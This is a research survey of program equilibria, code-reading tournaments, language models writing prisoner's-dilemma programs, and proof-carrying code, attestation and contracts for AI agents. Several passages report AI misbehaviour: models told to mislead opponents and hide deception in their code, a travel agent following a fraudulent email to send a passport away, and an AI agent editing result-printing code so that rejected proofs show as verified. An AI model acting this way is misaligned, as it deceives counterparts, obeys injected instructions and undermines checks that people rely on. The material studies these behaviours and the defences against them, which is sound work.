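Duclaux and colleagues instead proved what the programs do and checked the proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. Lean has a small core program that verifies every step, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. This mattered because AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. The work took about two months and produced roughly 159,000 lines.

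About 96,000 of those lines prove the general fact that S can check its own proofs with limited resources, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem needs. Proving the outcomes for particular programs took only about 20,000 lines. The twelve programs form 78 possible pairings, counting each program against its own copy. The team settled 69 of them, and the other nine depend on the open problem about consistency proofs.

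Their work also corrected a mistake about a very short program. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues, who invented the program, had set its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. But if DIMCID can prove that it defects, it can also prove the conditional, because "I cooperate" is false. So DIMCID defects if it can prove that it defects, and by Löb's theorem it defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough.

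### Writing code that others can prove things about

A programmer who wants others to verify that a program cooperates should make its cooperation follow from something the program does or finds. CupodTrollBot could easily meet this standard by comparing its opponent's file with CupodBot's, instead of searching for a proof that the opponent is CupodBot. It would treat every opponent as before, except that it would also recognise CupodBot when the budget was too small for a proof. A proof in S could then follow the comparison step by step to show that the program cooperates with DupocBot, and the number of characters needed would grow only slowly with *k*. DupocBot would find that proof at large budgets and cooperate in return.

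If a program has to rely on a search that may fail, its author can keep the search's budget well below the budgets of its likely readers. The author also has reason not to hide the decision in tangled code, since DupocBot defects against cooperators it can't verify. Critch and colleagues say that DupocBot rewards "legible cooperation". They similarly advise institutions to replace policies like CupodBot's with policies like DupocBot's before revealing their inner workings. Otherwise, organisations that cooperate only because they can't predict each other's defection may stop cooperating once they can see inside each other.

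DupocBot's cooperation is easier to verify than its retaliation, because it cooperates when it finds a proof but defects against DefectBot when its search fails. This difference matters to an opponent that checks both. Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PrudentBot that runs its two tests in S with the same budget *k*. If certificates of failure don't fit within that budget, PrudentBot can't confirm that DupocBot would punish a defector, so the two programs defect against each other. Two of these PrudentBots would defect against each other for the same reason. If the certificates fit, both pairs cooperate.

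## What happens when programs really read each other's code?

DupocBot's exhaustive search is far too slow to run, so games between working programs have relied on other ways of reading code. Hobbyists have held contests between programs that could inspect or run each other, and researchers have tested language models on reading and writing such programs. All but one of the contest winners ran their opponent's code to see what it would do. The other ignored the code, and none of the winners searched for proofs.

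### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen organised a one-round tournament on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Each of the 21 entrants submitted a function in Scheme, a language that makes it easy for one program to handle another as data. The function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both programs cooperated, they got 2 points each, and if both defected, they got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 3 points and the other got 0. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected.

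Each program played the other 20 once, so each would have scored 40 if all had cooperated. CliqueBot would have been useless, because the rules allowed one entry per person and banned copying other people's code.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists Margaret Sy as the winner with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. Sy's defected 80% of the time, and the other two defected 50% of the time. A forum member then ran the tournament another 100 times, and the ranking changed.

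| Entry | What it did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | Cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| **selbram** | Defected against everyone in the official run | 34 | 36.15 |
| **Margaret Sy** | Defected 80% of the time, at random | 39 | 34.95 |
| **BloodyShrimp** | Simulated opponents and tried to trick other simulators | 34 | 34.37 |
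| **So8res** | Simulated opponents and tried to trick other simulators | 33 | 32.93 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Tossed a coin | 36 | 32.48 |
| **rpglover64** | Tossed a coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| **CooperateBot** | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

Luck explains much of the official ranking. With these payoffs, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. For a program that chooses by coin flip, the flips alone therefore give its total over 20 matches a standard deviation of √20/2, or about 2.2 points. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28.

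Two programs that nearly always defected finished at the top in the reruns, which makes sense given how the others behaved. CooperateBot got 2 points from each opponent that cooperated, so its average of 26.12 means that about 13 of its 20 opponents did. If selbram's program defected throughout the reruns, it got 1 point from every opponent and 2 more from each that cooperated, so about eight opponents cooperated with it. Cooperating therefore led only about five more opponents to cooperate, which added about 10 points, but it gave up 1 point in each of 20 matches. It would have scored higher than defecting only if more than ten opponents, over half the field, had cooperated because of it.

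### Why the intricate entries did badly

Most of the ambitious programs simulated their opponents, and simulation works badly against random players. A program that simulates a coin-flipper gets the result of one toss but plays against another. If it copies that result, it cooperates half the time for no reason and averages 1.5 points, instead of the 2 it would get by always defecting. The coin-flipper also averages 1.5 points against this program, but only 0.5 against one that always defects.

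The people who wrote these programs had mostly planned for each other. selbram's program was meant to copy its opponent's simulated move, but only if the opponent correctly reproduced its own code by quining. selbram expected to meet many similar programs and cooperate with them. No opponent passed this check in the official run, so the program amounted to a DefectBot and did well for that reason. BloodyShrimp's program checked for changes in the length of its opponent's code to judge when it could safely defect against another simulator, but most of its successful defections were against much simpler programs.

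Errors also hurt some programs' scores. nshepperd began with a version of PrudentBot, then removed the requirement that opponents defect against DefectBot, fearing that other programs would punish programs that exploited CooperateBot. This was probably a mistake, since three CooperateBots were entered, but it made little difference because the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code in the ordinary way. It averaged 26.55 points in the reruns. The last-placed program searched its opponent's code for the words "quine", "eval" and "thread", and cooperated with DefectBot, whose code contains none of them.

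Quinn deliberately added a nine-second wait to make the program harder to verify. An opponent that ran the program twice would exceed its ten-second limit and get 0 points instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. Quinn gained nothing directly, but lowering a rival's score is useful when only the top scorer gets a prize.

One entrant who submitted a CooperateBot had tried the opposite approach. Before the deadline, they had modeled the tournament using the strategies that others were discussing, many of which checked for cooperation with CooperateBot. CooperateBot, the easiest program to read, did fairly well in the model. In the real tournament, too few opponents made such checks, or made them correctly.

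Twenty-one programs are too few to rank different ways of reading code, especially when at least seven of them always cooperated or played at random. Several entrants also had little time or didn't know Scheme. The tournament does show that independently written programs can have complete access to each other's code and still mostly fail to cooperate. It also shows that an easily verified cooperator gains little unless many opponents can check that it cooperates and will cooperate only if it does.

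### Simulation in repeated games

LessWrong's next tournament, in 2014, made it easier for programs to work out what their opponents would do. The eleven programs played 100-round matches and could run their opponent's code before each move, though they could not inspect its text. Across 1,000 runs of an elimination contest, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place. Both simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection. If it would, they cooperated, and otherwise they usually defected. The programs that reached the later stages cooperated with one another almost throughout. An entry of nearly 500 dense lines, which sorted its opponents into many types, never survived the first stage.

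Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* describes a contest for very short JavaScript programs that Isaac King ran on the prediction-market site. Each program received its opponent's code, its own code, the history of the match and a function for running other programs. A match lasted between 1 and 100 rounds and used the same payoffs as Mennen's tournament, and King averaged the result over the rounds. Each person could enter three programs, at least two of them public, so entrants could design programs to beat opponents they had already seen.

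Of the 62 submissions, 42 were valid. King excluded eight before the contest, mostly because they altered data shared with other programs. Another twelve dropped out during the contest, nearly all because of errors or invalid moves. Each program would have scored 84 points if all had cooperated and 42 if all had defected.

A program by an entrant called Multicore won with 85.5 points, and was the only one to beat 84. Tit for tat came tenth with 66.2, DefectBot came 26th with 57.0 and CooperateBot came last with 42.3. In each round, the winning program simulated its opponent three times:

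1. It predicted the opponent's move in the current round.
2. It predicted the opponent's move in the next round if it defected now.
3. It predicted the move after that if it defected again.

Multicore's program played tit for tat if its three short simulations returned cooperate, defect and defect. Otherwise it defected. It therefore exploited unconditional cooperators, avoided being exploited by defectors, and cooperated with programs that would punish it for defecting. PrudentBot's two tests serve a similar purpose, but Multicore's program needed only those simulations.

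Two details kept the simulations from going wrong. The program showed the simulated opponent the code of tit for tat instead of its own, because tit for tat is short, familiar and involves no further simulation. It also built its own copy of the function that King's software used to run programs, so opponents that checked for simulation could not detect it. King printed the program's code, which is very hard for a person to read because all this is packed into 240 characters.

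Multicore later reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the results. The simulator still came first, followed by three programs with prepared responses to particular opponents, then one that analysed its opponent's code without running it. Two programs that used versions of permanent retaliation were next, ahead of a large group of tit for tat variants. The prepared responses worked because so much of the field's code was public, which is another example of the value of code that readers already know.

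Help from other entrants affected the exact scores. Some programs cooperated only with opponents that had particular identification numbers, and four of these favoured Multicore's. The author of three of those four had bet on Multicore and wanted to win the bet. Manifold quotes Multicore's calculation that the top five would have finished in the same order without such help, but the winner probably needed it to pass 84 points.

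### Can language models predict what a program will do?

Like a human programmer, a language model can read code without running it and without a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used a test called SPARC to measure how well this works. The test used 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library, averaging 76 lines each. Given one strategy's code, a model had to predict whether that strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to find the correct answers.

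They presented the code in three forms. The first was the original. For the second, they removed all comments and replaced the names of the strategies with meaningless ones. For the third, they scrambled almost every other name as well, leaving the logic intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original | Names masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
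| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first** | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning first** | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning first** | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| **Mistral Small, answer only** | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

Working through the code step by step helped every model that the researchers tested with and without it. Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models. For o4-mini, the results on masked and obfuscated code differed by about nine programs out of 239. The models were therefore mostly following the program's logic, not just recognising famous strategies by name. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

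The 85 strategies that make random choices were significantly harder to classify than the other 154. Some of this difficulty may come from the test itself. A strategy that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round has about a 35% chance of cooperating ten times in a row, so even a reader who understood the code perfectly could not predict the result of a single run with certainty.

SPARC's question is also fairly easy. For a deterministic strategy, a computer can answer it without error by running ten rounds, which takes a fraction of a second. The answer doesn't distinguish tit for tat from unconditional cooperation. A player deciding whether to cooperate also needs to know what the strategy does after a defection, which Multicore's program checked. Language models might be most useful for questions that no short simulation can settle, such as whether a program would ever defect first,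 but SPARC did not test those.

### Language models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models play repeated program games. Two copies of Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds against each other. The models then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs. They did this for ten stages, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing. Each program could also read its opponent's current code while it ran.

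One game was the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The researchers used three measures of the programs:

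- Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program. A program with no branches scores 1, and each yes-or-no test adds 1.
- Halstead effort estimates how much work it takes to understand a program, based on the number and variety of its operators and the values they act on.
- The Opponent Script Access Score traces how far the opponent's code influences a program's calculations as it runs.

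In the prisoner's dilemma, both complexity measures fell from stage to stage as the models settled on variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, they rose until a small drop at the end, because a good program there has to track positions, coins and the opponent's likely route. These measures describe how complicated the code looks, not how hard it is to predict. For example, the short program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is hard to predict but has a cyclomatic complexity of only 3.

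In both games, programs made the most use of their opponent's code in the first stage, and much less afterwards. The models still reacted to each other, though. From the second stage on, a judge model, GPT-4o, classified only 9.9% of the new programs as unrelated to what the opponent had just done. The models were now reading the code themselves. Each could study its opponent's last program and write a reply, which could be simple. In the first stage there was no earlier program to study, which probably explains why the programs did more of the reading then.

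This change gives up part of what makes program games different, because a program that looks only at past moves, unlike CliqueBot, cannot detect before it acts that its opponent has switched programs. Against tit for tat, an opponent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 32 points instead of the 30 it would get for cooperating throughout. The other model can respond only in the next stage, like a player in an ordinary repeated game.

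### Attempts at deception

The researchers told each model in these games to simply maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to mislead its opponent wherever that would help. They reminded the deceptive models that the opponent would see their code, and told them to hide any deception they built into it.

The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they frequently used feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. But they did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Like the plain score-maximisers, they took a moderate number of points from cooperative models. All three types generally scored best against cooperative opponents.

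The count of feints may overstate how deceptive the code was. The judge saw each model's written plan as well as its program, while the opponent saw only the program. In one Coin Game match, a model planned to simulate its opponent's reply to each possible move and to disguise this as a simple rule, using a decoy function and a misleading comment. The finished program contained neither, and the loop that simulated the replies was plainly visible.

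To see which goals would last, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics, a model in which types that score above average become more common. If type *i* makes up a share *xᵢ* of the population, its share grows at the rate

*xᵢ* × (average score of type *i* − average score of the population).

In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive models was stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. The simulation covered only one language model with three sets of instructions.

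A smaller experiment addressed CliqueBot's brittleness. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code, judging similarity by keywords and other features of the text. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This is far better than two differently worded CliqueBots would do, but the similarity tests may explain little of this, because the instructions also recommended opening with cooperation and falling back on rules such as tit for tat when the analysis was inconclusive. They also suggested trusting very short programs and being wary of long ones, a rule that would favour DefectBot. No opponent in the experiment imitated a cooperator's style to exploit the other program.

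### Reading code instead of neural networks

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit that the programs' authors do the reading. It starts from a problem with agents controlled by neural networks. A network may have millions of numerical settings, far too many for another network to take as input. The settings also describe behaviour poorly, because reordering a network's hidden nodes changes the list of settings but not what the network does. Ten nodes in one layer can be arranged in over 3.6 million ways. A program's source code is much shorter, and language models can already read it.

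In this method, OpenAI's o4-mini reads the opponent's program and writes a program in response. The software tests the new program for errors, plays it against the opponent, and gives the model written feedback for its next attempt. The two sides take turns. The finished program never reads any code itself, so the opponent's code affects it only through the model that wrote it.

Lin and colleagues tested this on games in which both players want the same outcome. In one, each player gets 11 points if both choose the first action, but each loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs settled on the best outcome almost at once. In a harder task, two agents had to meet at each piece of food and pick it up together. Results were unstable, with performance peaking at the sixteenth step and then dropping. Neither player in these games has a reason to deceive or exploit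 the other, so the experiments show that language models can use code to coordinate, but they don't show whether the method would sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best reply to a program that always cooperates is to defect.

### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues avoided the practical problems of reading code by proving what their programs would do. They then asked which programs players would choose from a library of eight. Three of these come from the 2013 LessWrong tournament. In their version of the game, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player loses 1.

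The table shows what each program scores against three of the others. TitForTatBot plays a single round, so it has no past moves to copy and instead tests how its opponent plays against CooperateBot.

| Program | When it cooperates | Against CooperateBot | Against TitForTatBot | Against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Always | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | Never | 3 | 0 | 0 |
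| **TitForTatBot** | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | If the opponent defects against DefectBot | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| **OBot** | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **EBot** | If the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or EBot | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| **DupocBot** | If it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
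| **CupodBot** | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The scores of DBot and EBot against DupocBot depend on the open problem about consistency proofs. The table assumes that DupocBot fails to find the proofs it needs.

The equilibria of this game fall into three groups. In one, everybody cooperates and gets 2 points. In another, everybody defects and gets 0. The third is a single equilibrium in which each player picks CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both players then cooperate with probability 11/18, and each averages 1.5 points.

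Duclaux and colleagues found that DupocBot has a share of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and that no other program appears in all of them. The 1/9 follows from the payoffs in the table. Suppose a player picks CooperateBot with probability *c*, TitForTatBot with probability *t* and DupocBot with probability *d*. These three all cooperate with one another, so an opponent who also uses them gets 2 points. In equilibrium, no other program can get more than that. DefectBot would get 3*c*, so *c* can be at most 2/3. OBot would get 2*c* + 3*t*, which must also be at most 2. Since the probabilities add up to 1, *d* must be at least (1 − *c*)/3. This bound is smallest when *c* is 2/3, so *d* is at least 1/9.

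This minimum depends heavily on the library. It comes from OBot, the only one of the eight programs that exploits TitForTatBot. Without OBot, both players could choose TitForTatBot every time, and DupocBot would not be needed. It is odd for the result to depend on OBot, since it defects against opponents that punish defectors, and one of the 2013 entrants singled it out as confused. The minimum also depends on the payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs, the same calculation gives DupocBot a minimum share of 1/4.

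In any library, if both players choose DupocBot and its budget is large enough, neither can do better by switching to another program, because DupocBot is unexploitable. By contrast, DefectBot, DBot and EBot would all gain by exploiting CooperateBot.

### Which equilibrium does a population reach?

Duclaux and colleagues also ran replicator dynamics on the eight programs from random starting mixtures. Every population they simulated ended in full cooperation. In some, only DupocBot survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Once everyone cooperates, these three earn the same, so selection favours none of them.

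Universal defection is also an equilibrium, but even a small share of DupocBots can disrupt it. Suppose a share *s* of the population uses DupocBot and the rest use DefectBot. The defectors get 0 points from every match. DupocBot gets 0 against them and 2 against its own kind, for an average of 2*s*, which is more than 0 however small *s* is. In the repeated game, tit for tat needed about 5% of the population because it cooperates once with each defector. DupocBot reads its opponent's code before moving, so it loses nothing to defectors.

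The population model also explains why cooperation could succeed here after doing so badly in 2013. Mennen's entrants played against a fixed field in which a third of the programs ignored their opponent, and exploiting those programs earned high scores. In a changing population, programs that let others exploit them become rarer, and the programs that exploited them then score lower.

The researchers repeated the analysis with three related libraries, of seven, ten and twelve programs. The equilibria fell into the same three groups each time. All of the simulated populations reached full cooperation with the seven- and twelve-program libraries, and 97.5% did with the ten-program library. When the researchers assumed instead that DupocBot finds the uncertain proofs, 95.9% of populations with the original eight programs reached full cooperation. Cooperation also generally increased as the researchers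 let the programs know more about each other.

These checks show that the result holds after some additions, but all four libraries contain DupocBot. They also don't penalize computation, so DupocBot can search through every proof within its limit without being at a disadvantage to DefectBot, which does no work. Programs that had to finish within Mennen's ten seconds would have to replace that search with something much faster.

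## Can a complex agent certify its cooperation cheaply?

An agent that wants to cooperate with DupocBot could supply a proof that it will cooperate, so that DupocBot does not have to search for one. The agent's author knows how the program works and can spend months on the proof, and everyone else then only has to check it. Such a proof is called a certificate, and the small trusted program that accepts or rejects certificates is called a checker.

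A complex agent has to certify something narrower than everything it might do. Proving that a large neural network will always keep an agreement may not be feasible. It is much easier to prove that a short program around the network enforces the agreement, or that the network's next action is consistent with it.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from operating systems. Some programs run faster inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty program there can damage everything else. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, divided the work of showing that such a program is safe between its producer and its recipient:

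1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which states what programs may do.
2. The producer derives from the program a logical statement that, if true, means the program obeys the policy. The producer then proves the statement and attaches the proof.
3. The recipient derives the statement again from the program it received, and a checker confirms that the attached proof establishes it.
4. The recipient runs the program as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

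*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) gives a small example. The kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and some data, and a program may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise changes the data. The main thing to prove is "if the tag is not zero, the program may change the data". That is the policy itself, so the proof is trivial. If someone deletes the test from the program, the statement to prove becomes "the program may change the data", whatever the tag is. The policy doesn't imply that, so the checker rejects the program.

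If a program is changed and its proof is still valid, the changed program is also safe, so the recipient doesn't need to know or trust whoever wrote the program.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and had to happen only once. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system in which everything the recipient has to trust, including the logic and the safety policy, comes to fewer than 2,700 lines of code. A more complex program may need a longer proof, but the amount of trusted code stays the same, and the recipient doesn't have to understand the program or the proof.

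Finding the proofs was the main practical difficulty. Necula and Lee automated this for their packet filters, which had no loops. Proofs about programs with loops also need invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop and can be very hard to find. But the developer of a program or an agent, unlike someone who must verify a finished one, can change it to make the proof easier, for example by adding a test before each risky step.

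### Whole policies, wrappers and single actions

A certificate for an agent can cover any of three things.

| What the author certifies | What the proof shows | What others can leave unread |
|---|---|---|
| **The whole policy** | Everything the agent could ever do keeps the agreement | The proof, and how the author found it |
| **A wrapper** | The agreement holds whatever the program inside the wrapper proposes | The program inside |
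| **A single action** | This action keeps the agreement in the present circumstances | The rest of the agent |

Certifying the whole policy gives the strongest guarantee, but the author has to prove something about every part of the agent that can affect its behaviour. A wrapper avoids this by controlling the decisions that matter to others. Certifying single actions avoids it too, but the agent needs a new proof each time it acts.

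### An opaque planner in a short wrapper

Suppose two delivery companies each use a large neural network to plan their routes. Every morning, each company can lend the other five trucks or keep them all, and the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. Neither company can predict what the other's network will do, so each puts its network inside this wrapper:

```
GuardedAgent, given the other company's file:
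    routes = run the planner, isolated, for at most 10 seconds
    if the wrapper in the other file is identical to this one:
        lend the first 5 trucks to the other company
    use routes for the remaining trucks
```

The agent cooperates, by lending the trucks, exactly when the wrappers match. If both companies use this wrapper, each gets 3 points, even if they retrain or replace their planners every day, because the comparison ignores the planner. Two such agents form a program equilibrium for the same reason as two CliqueBots, but the companies need to agree on only a few lines of code. This is Howard's idea of comparing only the part of the program that plays the game.

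The other company still has several things to check:

1. The wrapper lends the trucks whenever the test passes.
2. The planner cannot alter the wrapper or stop it from finishing.
3. The planner cannot act in any other way, such as by messaging the drivers to call the trucks back.
4. Five trucks from the top of the list are what the other company actually wants. They might all be broken down.
5. The company runs the file that it published.

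None of these requires understanding how the planner chooses routes. The first three concern the wrapper and the software that isolates the planner, so somebody can prove them once for everyone who uses the same design. The fourth concerns the agreement, and no proof about the code can settle it.

A planner could also help run the test. Suppose the wrapper is DupocBot, and the planner chooses the order in which DupocBot tries proofs. The search still covers every proof within the budget, so the planner affects how long DupocBot takes but not what it does. But with a realistic time limit, DupocBot would cooperate only if the planner found a proof in time, and others would again have to predict the planner. An opponent can remove this problem by attaching the proof, so the wrapper only has to check it.

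### Showing which code is running

The fifth item on the list matters because a company that could secretly run code other than what it published could deviate undetected, which rules out cooperation in equilibrium. Remote attestation provides evidence of what is running. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that the machine's other software cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of its code, then signs a statement containing the fingerprint with a key that the program's owner doesn't have. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of the published code and check whether it matches the signed one.

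*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version for developers who want to keep their AI agents' instructions private. The public wrapper contains a guardrail, a filter that checks what goes into and comes out of the agent. The private agent loads only after the hardware has fingerprinted the wrapper. Each signed statement also covers the user's message and the agent's reply, which ties the evidence to that reply.

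The team altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the reply in another 100, and verification caught every change. Running in the protected environment made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Producing a statement took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. Hosting cost 18.5 times as much as on a small ordinary server, but only about 19 cents an hour.

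This evidence shows that the guardrail ran, but the reply could still be unsafe. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails the team used, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and look for ways past it. GuardedAgent's test is less vulnerable to this because it checks only whether two pieces of text match.

Attestation also depends on the hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that researchers compromised encrypted data by attaching a device between the processor and its memory. AMD does not plan a fix, because its design was not meant to withstand physical attacks. This is a serious gap if the agent runs on its owner's machine, since the owner has a motive to cheat. Two companies that distrust each other would do better to run their agents in a data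 centre that neither controls.

### A proof for every action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply Necula's division of labour to individual actions. An AI agent works inside a program called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools, such as one for booking hotels. Before each use of a tool, the agent must submit a proof that the action complies with a contract. The Airlock determines what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

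In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has these terms:

- Spending commitments, including fees, may not exceed €2,000.
- The agent may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model gives the ratings, using a prompt that both sides fixed in advance.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.
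- The agency receives €300, which the Airlock holds, once its agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa. The family gets the money back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the request because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then tries again and gets the same result. It then finds a hotel rated 8 and books the first night for €900. Later, it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries to do so, but there is no valid proof that sending the passport complies with the contract, so the passport isn't sent. The Airlock doesn't have to recognise the conflict of interest or the fraudulent email.

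Let *C*(*s*) mean that the state of affairs *s* satisfies the contract, and let *D*(*s*, *s*′) mean that using the tool in state *s* could lead to *s*′, either during the action or at its end. The agent must prove, for every *s* and *s*′:

if *s* fits what the agent can see, and *C*(*s*) and *D*(*s*, *s*′) hold, then *C*(*s*′) holds.

It must also prove that *D* allows at least one result for each such *s*. Otherwise the statement could be true only because the tool's description doesn't cover that use. For the €900 booking, the proof needs little more than 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7. That leaves at most €1,100 for the other two nights.

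Since the contract holds at the start and every permitted action preserves it, it holds throughout, whatever the agent's motives. This requires that the checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as described, and that the tool descriptions cover everything that could happen, including changes from outside. The parties can use remote attestation to confirm which version of the Airlock is running.

A contract of this kind can block forbidden actions, but it can't make the agent do anything useful. An agent that never submits a valid proof breaks no rule, and the family gets its money back but doesn't get a holiday. Similarly, an Airlock could stop an agent from defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but it could guarantee cooperation only if doing nothing counted as cooperating.

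The contract may also fail to capture what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues describe one that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so every proof could be valid and the trip still useless. They suggest using other AI agents to draft contracts and look for bad outcomes that the terms allow. This could catch many such mistakes but can't show that none remain.

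They have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs they need in time, or what resources this takes. Existing software can prove simple arithmetic automatically, and authors can reuse general results about common tools such as payments. Harder contracts may need a specialised AI prover, and a proof can arrive too late because each is valid for only a limited number of the Airlock's own steps.

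### Checking the checkers

A faulty checker would undermine all of these designs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, write all the code for checkers and all the proofs of their correctness. A human reviewed only the specifications.

The checkers verify answers from solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of conditions. If a solver finds a solution, anyone can test it. If it reports that none exists, others need a certificate. Consider these four conditions on *x* and *y*, each of which can be true or false:

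1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

A certificate that they can't all hold needs two more lines. Line 5 is "*x* is true" and cites lines 1 and 2, which would require *y* to be both true and false if *x* were false. Line 6 is a contradiction and cites lines 5, 3 and 4. The checker follows the citations and never has to search, even when a certificate takes up several gigabytes.

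Philipp tested the checkers on 3,726 questions that Verus, a tool for verifying programs, had sent to a solver. They certified every answer in 1,345 seconds, including a check that the questions had the right meaning. Verus's original work had taken 1,405 seconds. Checking can therefore take about as long as finding the answer, whereas it took only a few milliseconds for a packet filter. In a second test, two separately written checkers both accepted 15,662 proofs from 15,693 runs of another solver. The Verus questions came from small example programs and the checkers themselves, so they don't show how well the method would handle other people's code.

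The project found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One widely used checker accepted a "proof" that never reached a contradiction. The solver Sundance produced a valid proof for a different problem from the one in its input. This is why the recipient in Necula's scheme and the Airlock both independently determine what needs to be proved.

Philipp also attacked the system. The verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the ordinary software around them failed in six places. In one case, an AI agent had changed the code that prints the result, and the program could then report a rejected proof as verified. Philipp fixed these gaps and repeated the attacks, which then failed. Users still have to trust several compilers, the programs that read the input files and, above all, the specifications.

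### Short proofs of long calculations

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes certificates that stay short even when the facts behind them are extensive. The first step turns a policy into an algebraic expression that equals zero if an action obeys the policy and is positive otherwise. An equation *a* = *b* becomes (*a* − *b*)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of such terms is zero only if every term is. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is.

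Suppose a payment *t* must equal the price *p* plus the fee *f*, and must go to account 17 or account 23. If *r* is the account that receives it, the policy becomes

(*t* − *p* − *f*)² + (*r* − 17)² × (*r* − 23)² = 0.

With a price of 250, a fee of 10 and a payment of 260 to account 23, the left side is 0. If the payment is 261, the left side is 1.

Cryptographic software can then produce a short proof that the agent knows values that make the expression zero. The reader checks this proof without repeating the calculation and, if the agent prefers, without seeing the private values. The certificate also identifies the action and the version of the policy, so the agent can't reuse a proof about something else.

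Such a proof is extremely strong evidence but not a logical certainty, because it relies on cryptographic assumptions and leaves a tiny chance of error. Gabbay points out that it also can't show that the policy is good or that the software translating the policy into algebra has no bugs. The design is still a proposal, with no measurements yet of how much computation the proofs would take.

### Certifying code that stays secret

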